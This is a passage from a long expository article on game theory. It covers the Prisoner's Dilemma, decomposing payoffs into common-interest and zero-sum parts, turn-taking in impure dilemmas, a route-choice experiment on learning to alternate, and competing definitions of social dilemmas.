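If a game with equal gains from switching is repeated, each player's total payoff depends only on how often each of them cooperates. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* notes that the timing then makes no difference. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 2 and 0, and each player cooperates once in two rounds. Each gets 3 + 2 = 5 if they cooperate in the same round and 5 + 0 = 5 if they cooperate in different rounds. In the running example, where P is 1 instead of 2, the timing matters because each gets 4 if they cooperate in the same round and 5 if they cooperate in different rounds.

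*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) considers a donation game among N players, each equally likely to meet any of the others. However many cooperate, a cooperator's expected payoff is lower than a defector's by c + b/(N − 1). The b/(N − 1) term arises because a defector has one more cooperator among the possible partners than a cooperator has. A player who switches from cooperation to defection still gains no more than c. As the population grows, the extra term shrinks and the difference approaches c.

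Biologists use the donation game to study when natural selection favours helping relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act if the benefit to the recipient (b), multiplied by the relatedness of the two individuals, exceeds the cost to the helper (c). *Matrix games between full siblings* points out that full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the rule predicts cooperation if b > 2c. The rule thus gives half weight to a player's effect on their sibling, which has no bearing on whether a strategy is dominant. If b is between c and 2c, mutual cooperation would benefit both siblings, but the rule does not predict it.

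### Common interest and conflict

Böörs and colleagues divide the payoffs differently. They write a game as the sum of two others. In the common-interest part, both players get the average of their two original payoffs. In the zero-sum part, each gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If Row defects alone in the running example, the payoffs are 5 for Row and 0 for Column. The average is 2.5 and half the difference is also 2.5, so Row gets 2.5 + 2.5 and Column gets 2.5 − 2.5. The same calculation for every outcome gives these two games:

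| Common-interest part | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Row plays D** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

| Zero-sum part | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 0, 0 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| **Row plays D** | 2.5, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

C is strictly dominant in the common-interest part, where it yields 3 rather than 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 rather than 1 against a defector. D is strictly dominant in the zero-sum part, where it yields 2.5 more than C against either opponent. In the original game, which is the sum of the two parts, D yields 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 more than C against a cooperator (T − R) and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 more against a defector (P − S). D is therefore strictly dominant in the original game, because its advantage in the zero-sum part is larger than its disadvantage in the common-interest part.

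For the general case, let z = (T − S)/2, the advantage of D in the zero-sum part. Let u = R − (T + S)/2 and v = (T + S)/2 − P, the advantages of C in the common-interest part against a cooperator and a defector. Then

T − R = z − u, P − S = z − v, and R − P = u + v

A game is dilemmatic exactly when z is greater than both u and v, and u + v is positive. Deadlock fails the last condition. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one of u and v can be negative, if R is below the midpoint or P is above it. C is then not dominant in the common-interest part. A game has equal gains from switching exactly when u = v.

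Abdou and colleagues credit this split to a 2013 paper by Kalai and Kalai. It works for any two-player game, but it depends on the units of the payoffs. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, each player either wins or loses 1. Doubling Row's payoffs changes neither player's best responses, but the players' average payoff in each outcome is no longer zero, so a common-interest part appears. Abdou and colleagues raise the same difficulty about Candogan and colleagues' decomposition. Unlike dominance, the split needs a common scale for both players, which is natural in a symmetric game.

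### Which part causes the dilemma?

Böörs and colleagues argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma is interesting because of the tension between common interest and self-interest. Szabó and Bunth (2018), in *Social dilemmas in multistrategy evolutionary potential games*, claim more specifically that the zero-sum part of a game causes social dilemmas when it is strong enough to change which equilibrium the players prefer. They compare it to the hand of Ate, the Greek goddess of delusion, in contrast to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

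A Prisoner's Dilemma needs a zero-sum part, because without one T would equal S, and a Prisoner's Dilemma always has T > S. But the zero-sum part can't produce a dilemma alone, since it gives both players a payoff of zero whether they both cooperate or both defect. Szabó and Bunth call it innocuous in isolation and point out that it can help players if it favours the same strategy as the common-interest part.

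The Deadlock example also makes it harder to blame the dilemma on one part. Adding 2 raised z from 1.5 to 2.5 and raised u and v from −0.5 to 0.5. Making cooperation more valuable to the other player increased the conflict and the common interest by the same amount, so the incentive to defect stayed at 2. In a donation game, z is (b + c)/2, which includes the benefit as well as the cost. We can therefore say with equal accuracy that the dilemma arises because conflict outweighs common interest, or because cooperation lowers one's own payoff and raises the other player's by more. The second description is easier to apply, because a change in b or c is a change in what one player's cooperation does.

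*Interplay of Elementary Interactions* gives both explanations. It attributes traditional dilemmas to the antisymmetric, or zero-sum, part of the payoff matrix, but it also shows that whether a game is a dilemma can depend on payoffs that a player's own choice does not affect.

### What the simulations tested

In both that paper and Szabó and Bunth, players on a square grid play against their four nearest neighbours. One randomly selected player at a time chooses again between the strategies, and is more likely to pick the one with the higher payoff. A noise parameter, K, determines how often players pick the one with the lower payoff.

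For the donation game, the result can be calculated without a simulation. A player receives the same benefits from the neighbours whichever strategy they choose, so b cancels out and the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(4c/K)). If c = 1 and K = 4, about 27 per cent of players cooperate, whether b is 2 or 200. Noise raises the average payoff because it leads more players to cooperate by mistake. With almost no noise, nearly everyone defects and the average payoff is close to 0. With a lot of noise, players choose almost at random and average nearly 2(b − c), half of what they would get if everyone cooperated.

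Szabó and Bunth also simulated games in which neighbours do better by choosing the same strategy. They compared a small addition to the common-interest part with an addition of the same size to the zero-sum part. Both had exactly the same effect on how often players chose each strategy, but at low noise only the common-interest addition increased the average payoff. When the two additions favoured different strategies and the zero-sum one was larger, most players ended up with the strategy that gave everyone a lower payoff.

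These results depend on players comparing their own payoffs from the two strategies. If they instead copy neighbours with higher payoffs, external effects do matter, because a neighbour's payoff includes the benefits that neighbour receives from others. *Interplay of Elementary Interactions* reports simulations of this kind of copying, in which populations with enough noise settled on the strategy that gave others more.

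Böörs and colleagues tested whether their split identifies differences that matter in repeated games. They used the signs and relative sizes of z, u and v to sort symmetric games into 24 classes, four of which are kinds of Prisoner's Dilemma. They then ran an evolutionary tournament among the 32 strategies that have a fixed opening move and base each later move only on the previous round. Each match lasted 50 rounds, more successful strategies left more copies, and the process continued for a million generations. The mix of strategies never changed abruptly within a class, and all but one type of boundary between classes marked a change in the success of at least one strategy. At the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock, for example, playing the same move in every round became more or less common.

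This is some evidence that the classes are useful for studying repeated play, although Böörs and colleagues draw no conclusions about strategies with longer memories. It does not test what causes the dilemma in a single game, where D is dominant in all four kinds of Prisoner's Dilemma.

Only the boundary u = v, where the gains from switching are equal, made no clear difference. Böörs and colleagues had suggested a reason why it might matter. If both players are defecting, one who tries to start cooperation gives up P − S, and the other gives up T − R by cooperating in return. In the running example these losses are 1 and 2, so the player who starts gives up less than the one who responds. When T, R, P and S are 5, 4, 1 and −1, the losses are 2 and 1, and the player who responds gives up less. Böörs and colleagues found no earlier discussion of this difference and left open whether it affects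 how people play.

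## When mutual cooperation is not the best the pair can do

If two players in the running example took turns defecting, each would average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If T rises from 5 to 10, the payoffs stay in the same order, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but players who take turns now average 5 each, which is more than they would get by always cooperating.

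The ordering T > R > P > S does not determine how the midpoint of T and S, (T + S)/2, compares with R or P. That comparison requires cardinal payoffs. Writers who use them often add a condition comparing the midpoint with R and, much more rarely, discuss one comparing it with P.

### Two conditions on the midpoint

The condition on R is R ≥ (T + S)/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names it after Anatol Rapoport, Albert Chammah and Robert Axelrod, who all used it. *The Problem of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984), the opening chapter of a book on repeated games, includes the strict version, R > (T + S)/2, in the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma so that players cannot escape the dilemma by "taking turns exploiting each other".

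If R is at least as large as the midpoint of T and S, no method of choosing moves, including turn-taking and coin tosses, can give both players an expected payoff above R. The average of their expected payoffs is a weighted average of three numbers: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and the midpoint for an outcome in which only one defects. None of these is larger than R, so the average can't be either, and at least one player gets R or less. If the midpoint is larger than R, both players can expect more than R by tossing a fair coin to decide who defects.

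The condition on P is that P ≤ (T + S)/2. Together, the two conditions secure the property that, according to the Encyclopedia, drew Gauthier to the game: players gain at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose from their own. The benefit is R − S or T − P, and the cost is P − S or T − R. R > P already puts R − S above P − S and T − P above T − R. The two remaining comparisons are the midpoint conditions in another form:

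- R − S ≥ T − R is equivalent to R ≥ (T + S)/2.
- T − P ≥ P − S is equivalent to P ≤ (T + S)/2.

If both conditions hold, the smaller benefit is at least as large as the larger cost. Every donation game meets both conditions because its midpoint is halfway between P and R.

Gauthier's original argument does not require R to exceed the average of T and S. In *Morality and Advantage*, Gauthier (1967) argues that a moral system can benefit everyone even though it requires some acts that are bad for the people who perform them. His example is a disarmament pact between two nations that can each violate it in secret. He ranks the outcomes from 1 to 4 and infers that each nation gains less from its own violations than it loses from the other's, because each prefers mutual adherence to mutual violation. That inference uses only R > P, so it also covers payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, where R is 3 and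 the average of T and S is 5. In *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kuhn (2016) describes the game's role in Gauthier's moral theory as central but shifting.

A Prisoner's Dilemma can fail one midpoint condition but not both, because failing both would require P to be above the midpoint and R below it, whereas the game requires R to be greater than P.

### Cooperating with a shared probability

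Players who cannot communicate cannot toss a coin together or agree whose turn it is. But each can still randomise privately. Suppose both cooperate with the same probability x, independently of each other. Each player's expected payoff is then

E(x) = x²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + (1 − x)²P

With T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this simplifies to 1 + 8x − 6x², which is highest at x = 2/3. The probability is then 4/9 that both players cooperate, 4/9 that exactly one does, and 1/9 that neither does. Each player gets 11/3, or about 3.67, on average. That is more than R, but less than the 5 from turn-taking because independent players sometimes both defect or both cooperate. Any shared probability of cooperating strictly between 1/3 and 1 gives both players more on average than always cooperating.

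To find the best x in general, consider how E(x) changes as x rises. Its slope is T + S − 2P at x = 0 and 2R − T − S at x = 1, and it changes steadily in between. Setting the slope to zero gives

x* = (S + T − 2P) / (2(S + T − R − P))

*Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation* (Stark, 2010) gives the same formula. It is correct only if the midpoint is greater than both R and P, so that E(x) rises at first and falls later. Otherwise the best shared probability is 1 if R is greater than P, and 0 if P is greater than R. For the running example the formula gives 3/2, which is not a probability. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, it gives 1/4, which is the worst shared probability. The midpoint is then 2.5, which is below P, so a little cooperation makes both players worse off. At x = 1/4 each player gets 2.875, compared with 3 from mutual defection. They do better than mutual defection only when x is above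 1/2.

If both midpoint conditions hold, the slope is never negative, and every increase in the shared probability of cooperating helps both players.

Players still have an incentive to defect. If the other player cooperates with probability 2/3, a player who always defects gets 10 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 7 on average, instead of 3.67. Under turn-taking, the player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 but could get 1 by defecting.

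### Pure and impure dilemmas

In *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Kuhn and Moresi (1995) complain that a good definition of the game is surprisingly hard to find. (This is Steven Kuhn, not the Harold Kuhn who told the story of Tucker's seminar.) Authors usually tell a story and give a matrix, and the conditions they do state don't always agree with one another or with the standard examples. Kuhn and Moresi call a Prisoner's Dilemma pure if no combination of mixed strategies gives one player a higher expected payoff than mutual cooperation without giving the other a lower one. In a symmetric game, this means that R is at least as large as the midpoint of T and S. A game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is pure, and one with payoffs 10, 3, 1 and 0 is impure.

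For games without symmetry, the Encyclopedia gives the condition as

(T_r − R_r)(T_c − R_c) ≤ (R_r − S_r)(R_c − S_c)

where the subscripts stand for Row and Column. To see where it comes from, suppose the players draw lots so that Row defects alone with probability p and Column defects alone with probability 1 − p. Compared with mutual cooperation:

- Row gains if p(T_r − R_r) > (1 − p)(R_r − S_r).
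- Column gains if (1 − p)(T_c − R_c) > p(R_c − S_c).

Row therefore needs p/(1 − p) to exceed (R_r − S_r)/(T_r − R_r), and Column needs it to be below (T_c − R_c)/(R_c − S_c). Some p satisfies both exactly when the condition for purity fails. The same calculation applies to players who randomise privately, if both are unlikely to defect and p/(1 − p) is replaced by the ratio of Row's probability of defecting to Column's.

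Checking each player's midpoint separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose Row's payoffs are 10, 3, 1 and 0 and Column's are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Column's midpoint is 2.5, so a fair coin would leave Column worse off than mutual cooperation. But a biased lottery can leave both players better off, because 7 × 2 = 14 is greater than 3 × 3 = 9, which makes the game impure. If Row defects alone 35 per cent of the time and Column defects alone the other 65 per cent, Row averages 3.5 and Column 3.25. Flood and Dresher's game is pure, because 0.5 × 1 is less than 1.5 × 2.

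Whether purity belongs in the definition depends on what the definition is for. In a single play, D is dominant and mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation, whether or not the game is pure. Requiring purity would also make it impossible to identify a Prisoner's Dilemma from rankings alone. Axelrod writes a few pages after the definition that only the order of each player's payoffs matters, which cannot be right if the midpoint condition is part of it. The condition is more useful in repeated play, because when it fails, the players have two ways to do better than mutual defection, and the obvious one, mutual cooperation, is not the best. Calling such games impure Prisoner's Dilemmas records that difference without excluding them. The Encyclopedia reports no known case of anyone making the condition on P part of the definition.

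*Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma* (Neill, 2003) gives several examples of the symmetric impure game. In one, two companies each decide whether to release a new version of a product, at a cost of 2. If neither or both release one, they share the market and each takes in 3. If only one does, it takes in 9 and the other gets nothing. Releasing is D, so T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and alternating releases would earn each company an average of 3.5 per period. In another example, a gift costs the giver 4 and is worth 8 to the recipient, so T = 8, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −4, and mutual giving is best. But if simultaneous gifts tend to duplicate each other, at a cost of 3 to each person, R falls to 1. Taking turns would give each person an average of 2, so it becomes better than mutual giving.

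Kaplan and Ruffle's *Which Way to Cooperate* describes turn-taking in markets. Bidders in repeated auctions can collude by taking turns bidding, and film studios and makers of baseball cards stagger their releases to reduce competition. This benefits the firms but may not benefit their customers. Axelrod points out more generally that cooperation in this sense need not be desirable for anyone outside the game.

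### Averages for each player and totals for the pair

Averaging T and S may look like a comparison between one person's utility and another's, which cardinal payoffs do not permit by themselves. However, the midpoint averages two payoffs to the same player. It is what that player expects from a fair coin toss for who defects. To see that no comparison is involved, take the payoffs 10, 3, 1 and 0 and multiply Column's by ten, which changes only the unit of Column's scale:

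| | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| **Row defects alone** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Column defects alone** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Fair coin for who defects alone** | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The coin toss is still better than mutual cooperation for both players, by their own standards. The change doesn't affect the condition for purity either, because it multiplies both sides of it by ten.

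The change does affect comparisons of total payoffs. Before it, either player defecting alone produced a total of 10, compared with 6 from mutual cooperation. Afterwards, mutual cooperation produces 33, which is more than the 10 produced when Row defects alone but less than the 100 produced when Column does. Statements about which outcome is best for the pair, such as Stark's description of an outcome as "system optimal", therefore require a common scale. They are easy to confuse with statements about lotteries because, in a symmetric game, T + S > 2R expresses both.

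The lottery is better for both players only before the coin lands, since the loser then gets S, the worst payoff in the game. Turn-taking over many rounds avoids this, but it requires the further assumption that payoffs from different rounds can be added up. If players care less about later rounds, whoever cooperates first is at a disadvantage. Suppose each round counts for a fraction d of the one before. With payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, the player who cooperates first gets 0 and then 10d, compared with 3 and then 3d from mutual cooperation. Alternating is better for that player only if d is greater than 3/7.

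### Where dominance does harm outside the Prisoner's Dilemma

If average payoffs count, the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer the only symmetric two-by-two game in which playing dominant strategies leaves both players worse off than they could be.

Suppose D is strictly dominant. Some shared mixed strategy or turn-taking is better for both players than mutual defection exactly when R or the midpoint (T + S)/2 is greater than P. If R > P, both can cooperate with probability 1. If the midpoint is greater than P, they can take turns defecting, or each can cooperate with a small probability x, because each player's expected payoff E(x) rises from P as x increases from 0. If neither exceeds P, no shared mixed strategy or turn-taking can give both players more than P, because the payoff is always a weighted average of R, P and the midpoint.

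Deadlock with T = 10, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 0 is an example of the new case. Both players do better under mutual defection than mutual cooperation, and no other single outcome is better for both. But if they take turns being the only one to defect, each averages 5. Private randomising also improves on mutual defection. If both cooperate with the probability given by the formula for x*, 4/10, each averages 3.8. If the two cafés that open on Sundays had these payoffs, they would do best to open on alternate Sundays.

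When D is dominant, S is always less than P, so the midpoint of S and T can be greater than P only if T is greater than P. This excludes Peace, Harmony and Concord, in which P is the highest payoff, and leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise.

The size of this wider group depends on how large the payoffs are. Suppose a computer draws all four from the same uniform distribution:

- In Deadlock, P and R are two random points between S and T. The larger of them, P, is below the midpoint only if both are in the lower half, which has a probability of 1/4. By the same argument, a quarter of Prisoner's Dilemmas are impure.
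- In Compromise, where T > P > S > R, only P is between S and T, so it is below the midpoint with probability 1/2.

Each of the three games occurs with probability 1/12. Playing dominant strategies therefore leaves both players worse off than they could be, at least on average, with probability 1/12 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/2) = 7/48, or nearly 15 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. Unlike the earlier figure of 1/12, the 7/48 would change with a different continuous distribution.

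### Partial cooperation dilemmas

Stark uses the name "partial cooperation dilemmas" for games in which D is dominant and the midpoint is greater than both R and P. The three kinds are the impure Prisoner's Dilemma and the versions of Deadlock and Compromise (which Stark calls "Route Choice") in which taking turns is best for the pair. If the players play twice and choose both moves in advance, defecting twice is still strictly dominant, but alternating gives each of them T + S instead of 2P. With the Deadlock payoffs above, each gets 10 instead of 6.

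Stark argues that researchers have neglected these games, and *How individuals learn to take turns* suggests that one reason is that many of them write ordinal payoffs as 4, 3, 2 and 1. With those numbers, the midpoint is 2.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock, below the second-highest payoff of 3. In Compromise it is 3, which only ties with P. Anyone who treats the ranks as quantities will conclude that turn-taking never helps in these games.

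To show how such games can arise, Stark adds a factor w to the donation game. Cooperating still costs c, and a player who defects against a cooperator still gets b. But if both cooperate, each gets wb − c instead of b − c. The payoffs are T = b, R = wb − c, P = 0 and S = −c. When w is above 1, the two acts of cooperation reinforce each other, and when it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other. As w falls, only R changes, and the game passes through five classes. With b = 4 and c = 1, the midpoint is always 1.5:

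| Range of w | With b = 4, c = 1 | Game | Example of w | R | Best shared probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above (b + c)/b | above 1.25 | Stag Hunt | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| (b + c)/2b to (b + c)/b | 0.625 to 1.25 | pure Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| c/b to (b + c)/2b | 0.25 to 0.625 | impure Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 to c/b | 0 to 0.25 | Deadlock | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.42 |
| below 0 | below 0 | Compromise | −0.5 | −3 | 0.25 |

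The last three rows are the partial cooperation dilemmas. Deadlock and Compromise always have a midpoint above P in this model, because P is 0 and the midpoint, (b − c)/2, is positive. Neill's duplicate gifts fit the third row, with b = 8, c = 4 and w = 5/8.

For example, one meerkat watching for predators protects the group, and a second adds little. Stark asks when natural selection would maintain a mixture of cooperators and defectors in such cases. Among relatives, a mixture is stable in all three kinds of dilemma if relatedness is greater than (P − S)/(T − P). In the model with w, this fraction is c/b, so the condition is again Hamilton's rule. (Stark also lists an upper limit for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in an impure one it is always above 1, so relatedness cannot exceed it.) Competition between groups, or interaction only with neighbours in a network, can maintain a mixture in the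 impure Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the other two.

### Do people learn to alternate?

Dirk Helbing, Hans-Ulrich Stark and two colleagues tested this with a traffic game, reported in *How individuals learn to take turns* and in Stark, Helbing and colleagues (2008), *Alternating cooperation strategies in a Route Choice Game*. Two people repeatedly chose between a freeway and a side road, without communicating. The payoffs to the person choosing the row were:

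| | Other takes side road (C) | Other takes freeway (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Side road (C)** | −200 | −100 |
| **Freeway (D)** | 300 | 0 |

In Compromise, T = 300, P = 0, S = −100 and R = −200. Taking the freeway is the dominant strategy, and both players get 0 points when they both take it. If they alternate between the two roads, each averages 100 points per round. If they randomise privately instead, the best shared probability of taking the side road is 1/4, which gives each an average of only 25 points per round.

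Twenty-four pairs played about 300 rounds each, and 17 of them settled into lasting alternation. During the first 50 rounds, average payoffs clustered near 0, as dominance would predict. By the last 50, the most common average was around 100. Over the whole experiment, participants averaged 64 points per round. One successful pair did not establish alternation until after round 220.

The researchers attribute the delay to chance. To discover alternation, the two players have to swap roads in the same round. If they change roads at random with frequencies r₁ and r₂, both change in the same round with probability r₁r₂, and in half of those cases they move in opposite directions. The expected wait is therefore 2/(r₁r₂) rounds. This is 50 rounds if each player changes roads once every five rounds, and 800 if each changes once every twenty, far longer than the experiment. The data fitted this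 formula well, and in some of the unsuccessful pairs at least one person rarely changed roads.

After playing in pairs, participants formed twelve groups of four for a similar game:

| Members who had learned to alternate | Groups | Groups that reached lasting alternation | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 77 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −19 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −35 |

Stark and colleagues conclude that inventing alternation may be harder than becoming willing to cooperate. However, people were not assigned to succeed or fail in the first game, and those who had learned to alternate may have been more willing to take turns from the start. The striking difference between the groups could therefore reflect experience, disposition or both.

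The instructions also helped by telling participants that everyone could average 100 points per round by varying their decisions. Compared with control experiments, this hint raised the frequency of changing roads by 75 per cent. The stakes were low, since 300 rounds of perfect alternation earned only 3 euros. The results show that many people can find turn-taking with a hint and enough rounds, but not how often they would find it without the hint. The researchers also conjecture that people alternate when the midpoint is above both R and P and otherwise settle on the same choice. However, all 24 pairs played with the same payoffs, so the results don't show whether behaviour changes at that boundary.

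## Wider definitions of a social dilemma

Stark counts some versions of Deadlock and Compromise as dilemmas because the players could do better by taking turns. More often, researchers who widen the term keep the condition that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection but drop the condition that defection is dominant. They disagree about what should replace it. In *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, Peña and Nöldeke (2023) complain that existing definitions conflict over which actions are cooperative and which games are dilemmas.

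### Dawes's two conditions

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who helped to establish the term "social dilemma", set two conditions for one in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). Each person gets a higher payoff by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, and everyone gets a lower payoff if all defect than if all cooperate. With two players and symmetric payoffs, these are the conditions for a dilemmatic game, so only the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies.

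Dawes was mainly interested in larger groups. Residents of Eugene, Oregon, were supposed to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. One car makes almost no difference to the air, so each resident was better off driving, but they were all worse off if everyone drove than if nobody did.

A definition could instead compare what a person gains with the harm to others. Dawes gives an example in which ten bulls on a shared pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each, but eleven would weigh 900 each. A herder who adds a second bull goes from 1,000 pounds of cattle to 1,800, while the total falls from 10,000 to 9,900. These gains and losses are all in pounds, but a driver's convenience is harder to compare with a cyclist's discomfort from breathing exhaust. Dawes's two conditions avoid this problem because they only compare payoffs to the same person.

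### Greed or fear

In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache used a wider set of conditions, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists:

- R > P, so players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so they prefer mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S, so they prefer mutual cooperation to an even chance of defecting alone or cooperating alone.
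- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Defection is dominant only if greed and fear are both present, but under the wider definition either one is enough to make a game a social dilemma. Macy and Flache studied three such games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has both greed and fear; Chicken, which has only greed; and the Stag Hunt, which has only fear.

Their inequalities don't match these three games exactly, because some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fail the third condition. The earlier Chicken matrix, with T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, narrowly fails it because 2R and T + S are both 6.

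The inequalities also let in two other rankings, R > P > T > S and R > P > S > T, which Bruns calls Assurance and Coordination. R is the highest payoff in both, so the first three conditions hold automatically, and P > S satisfies the fourth. Here is an example of Coordination:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 5, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 1 | 3, 3 |

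Two colleagues choosing software for a joint project could have these payoffs. They do best if both choose the better program (C) and second best if both choose the worse one (D). If they choose differently, the one with the better program gets a little use out of it and the other gets none. The lone "defector" gets the lowest payoff in the game, so choosing D does not exploit a colleague who chooses C.

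*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines the Stag Hunt as R > P > S with T no higher than R. This definition covers every ranking with fear but no greed, including the software game. It leaves only three games, but "Stag Hunt" then covers situations with little in common.

Another solution is to add the condition T > P, as *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) does. A defector must then do better when the other player cooperates than when they defect, which isn't true in the software game. Only the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt remain. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, get the same three games without using the midpoint, by requiring T and R both to be greater than P and S, together with greed or fear.

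### Defining cooperation first

Peña and Nöldeke call C cooperative in a two-player game if R > P and if switching from D to C never lowers the other player's payoff and sometimes raises it. They call a game a social dilemma if it has an evolutionarily stable strategy that is not the best strategy for everyone to share. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, any rare alternative does worse. A "cooperative dilemma" is a social dilemma in which C is cooperative. If no payoffs are tied, the only two-player examples are again the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

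The second definition alone would cover more games. The software game is a social dilemma under it, because mutual D is stable even though mutual C gives both players more. But C is not cooperative there, because switching to it lowers a defecting colleague's payoff from 3 to 0. Deadlock and Compromise also become social dilemmas if a mixture of strategies would give higher payoffs than the dominant one. Neither game has a cooperative action, because the strategy that is better when both players use it can lower the other player's payoff.

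A simpler approach keeps this definition of cooperation and adds only that C must not be dominant, even weakly. For two players the result is the same, but Peña and Nöldeke find the approach unsatisfactory for larger groups. A game with three players shows why:

| Number of the other two who cooperate | Payoff from C | Payoff from D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

C is cooperative but not dominant, since D has a higher payoff if exactly one of the others cooperates. But if each of the others cooperates independently with probability x, the expected advantage of C is 2x² − 2x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², or 5x² − 4x + 1, which is never less than 0.2. Selection would therefore favour cooperation in any population, and mutual cooperation gives everyone the highest payoff in the game, so individual and collective interests do not conflict.

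### Strict and partial dilemmas

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that some of Macy and Flache's conditions are justified only if players hold particular beliefs. For example, greed gives a player no reason to defect if they are sure that the other player will defect.

Willis and colleagues require that R > P and that each act of cooperation raise the players' total payoff, whatever the others do. The game is a strict social dilemma if D is also dominant, and a partial one if D yields a higher payoff against at least one choice by the other player. Their objection to Macy and Flache therefore also applies to their own partial dilemmas.

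For two players, the condition on totals means that 2R > T + S > 2P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no known definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma included the second inequality, T + S > 2P, but Willis and colleagues include it in their definition of a social dilemma. Their definition excludes a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, because the total falls from 6 to 5 when one of two defectors switches to cooperating. It also excludes a Stag Hunt in which anyone hunting rabbits catches the same number whatever the other hunter does, because T then equals P and S is lower than both, so T + S is less than 2P.

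A group's welfare can also be measured by the payoff of the worse-off player instead of the sum of payoffs. In the running example, cooperating with a defector then lowers welfare from 1 to 0. Willis and colleagues note that under this measure their definition still includes Chicken but excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

### The widest definitions

Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, argue for relaxing Dawes's definition to include Chicken and the Stag Hunt (which they call Assurance). They require only that defection be tempting "at times", because it pays the individual more, and that everyone be worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. In payoff terms, the game must have R > P and greed, fear or both. Taken literally, this definition covers seven of the twelve symmetric games.

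A still broader definition requires R > P and at least one of T > R, P > S and T > S. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) lists the eight rankings that satisfy it. The eighth is R > T > S > P, which Cooney calls the Prisoners' Delight and Bruns calls Concord. If R = 5, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, then C is dominant, and both players get 5 if they play it.

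In the Prisoners' Delight, the only sign of a conflict is that a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 1. Such an advantage can matter in biology, where success depends on doing better than others. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* follows the biologist Martin Nowak in treating it as one form of temptation, but calls a game only a "relaxed" social dilemma if temptation is present in some groups and not others. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* also includes the Prisoners' Delight, which it calls the harmony game, among its "generalized social dilemmas". But in Cooney's model, where groups are very large, cooperators outperform defectors in every mixed group playing this game, so calling it a dilemma makes the term too broad.

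The table applies six definitions to the twelve symmetric games. It labels the strategies so that R > P, which makes C the dominant strategy in the last five rows.

| Game | Dawes | Willis and colleagues (partial) | Peña and Nöldeke | Macy and Flache | Van Lange and colleagues | Cooney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T > R > P > S (Prisoner's Dilemma) | yes | if R > midpoint > P | yes | if R > midpoint | yes | yes |
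| T > R > S > P (Chicken) | no | if R > midpoint | yes | if R > midpoint | yes | yes |
| R > T > P > S (Stag Hunt) | no | if midpoint > P | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| R > P > T > S (Assurance) | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| R > P > S > T (Coordination) | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| T > S > R > P (Battle) | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| S > T > R > P (Hero) | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
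| R > T > S > P (Concord) | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| R > S > T > P (Harmony) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| R > S > P > T (Peace) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| S > R > T > P (Compromise) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| S > R > P > T (Deadlock) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Rankings included** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

### What players need to believe

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt require a player to predict what the other will do. If a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability q, the expected advantage of C over D is

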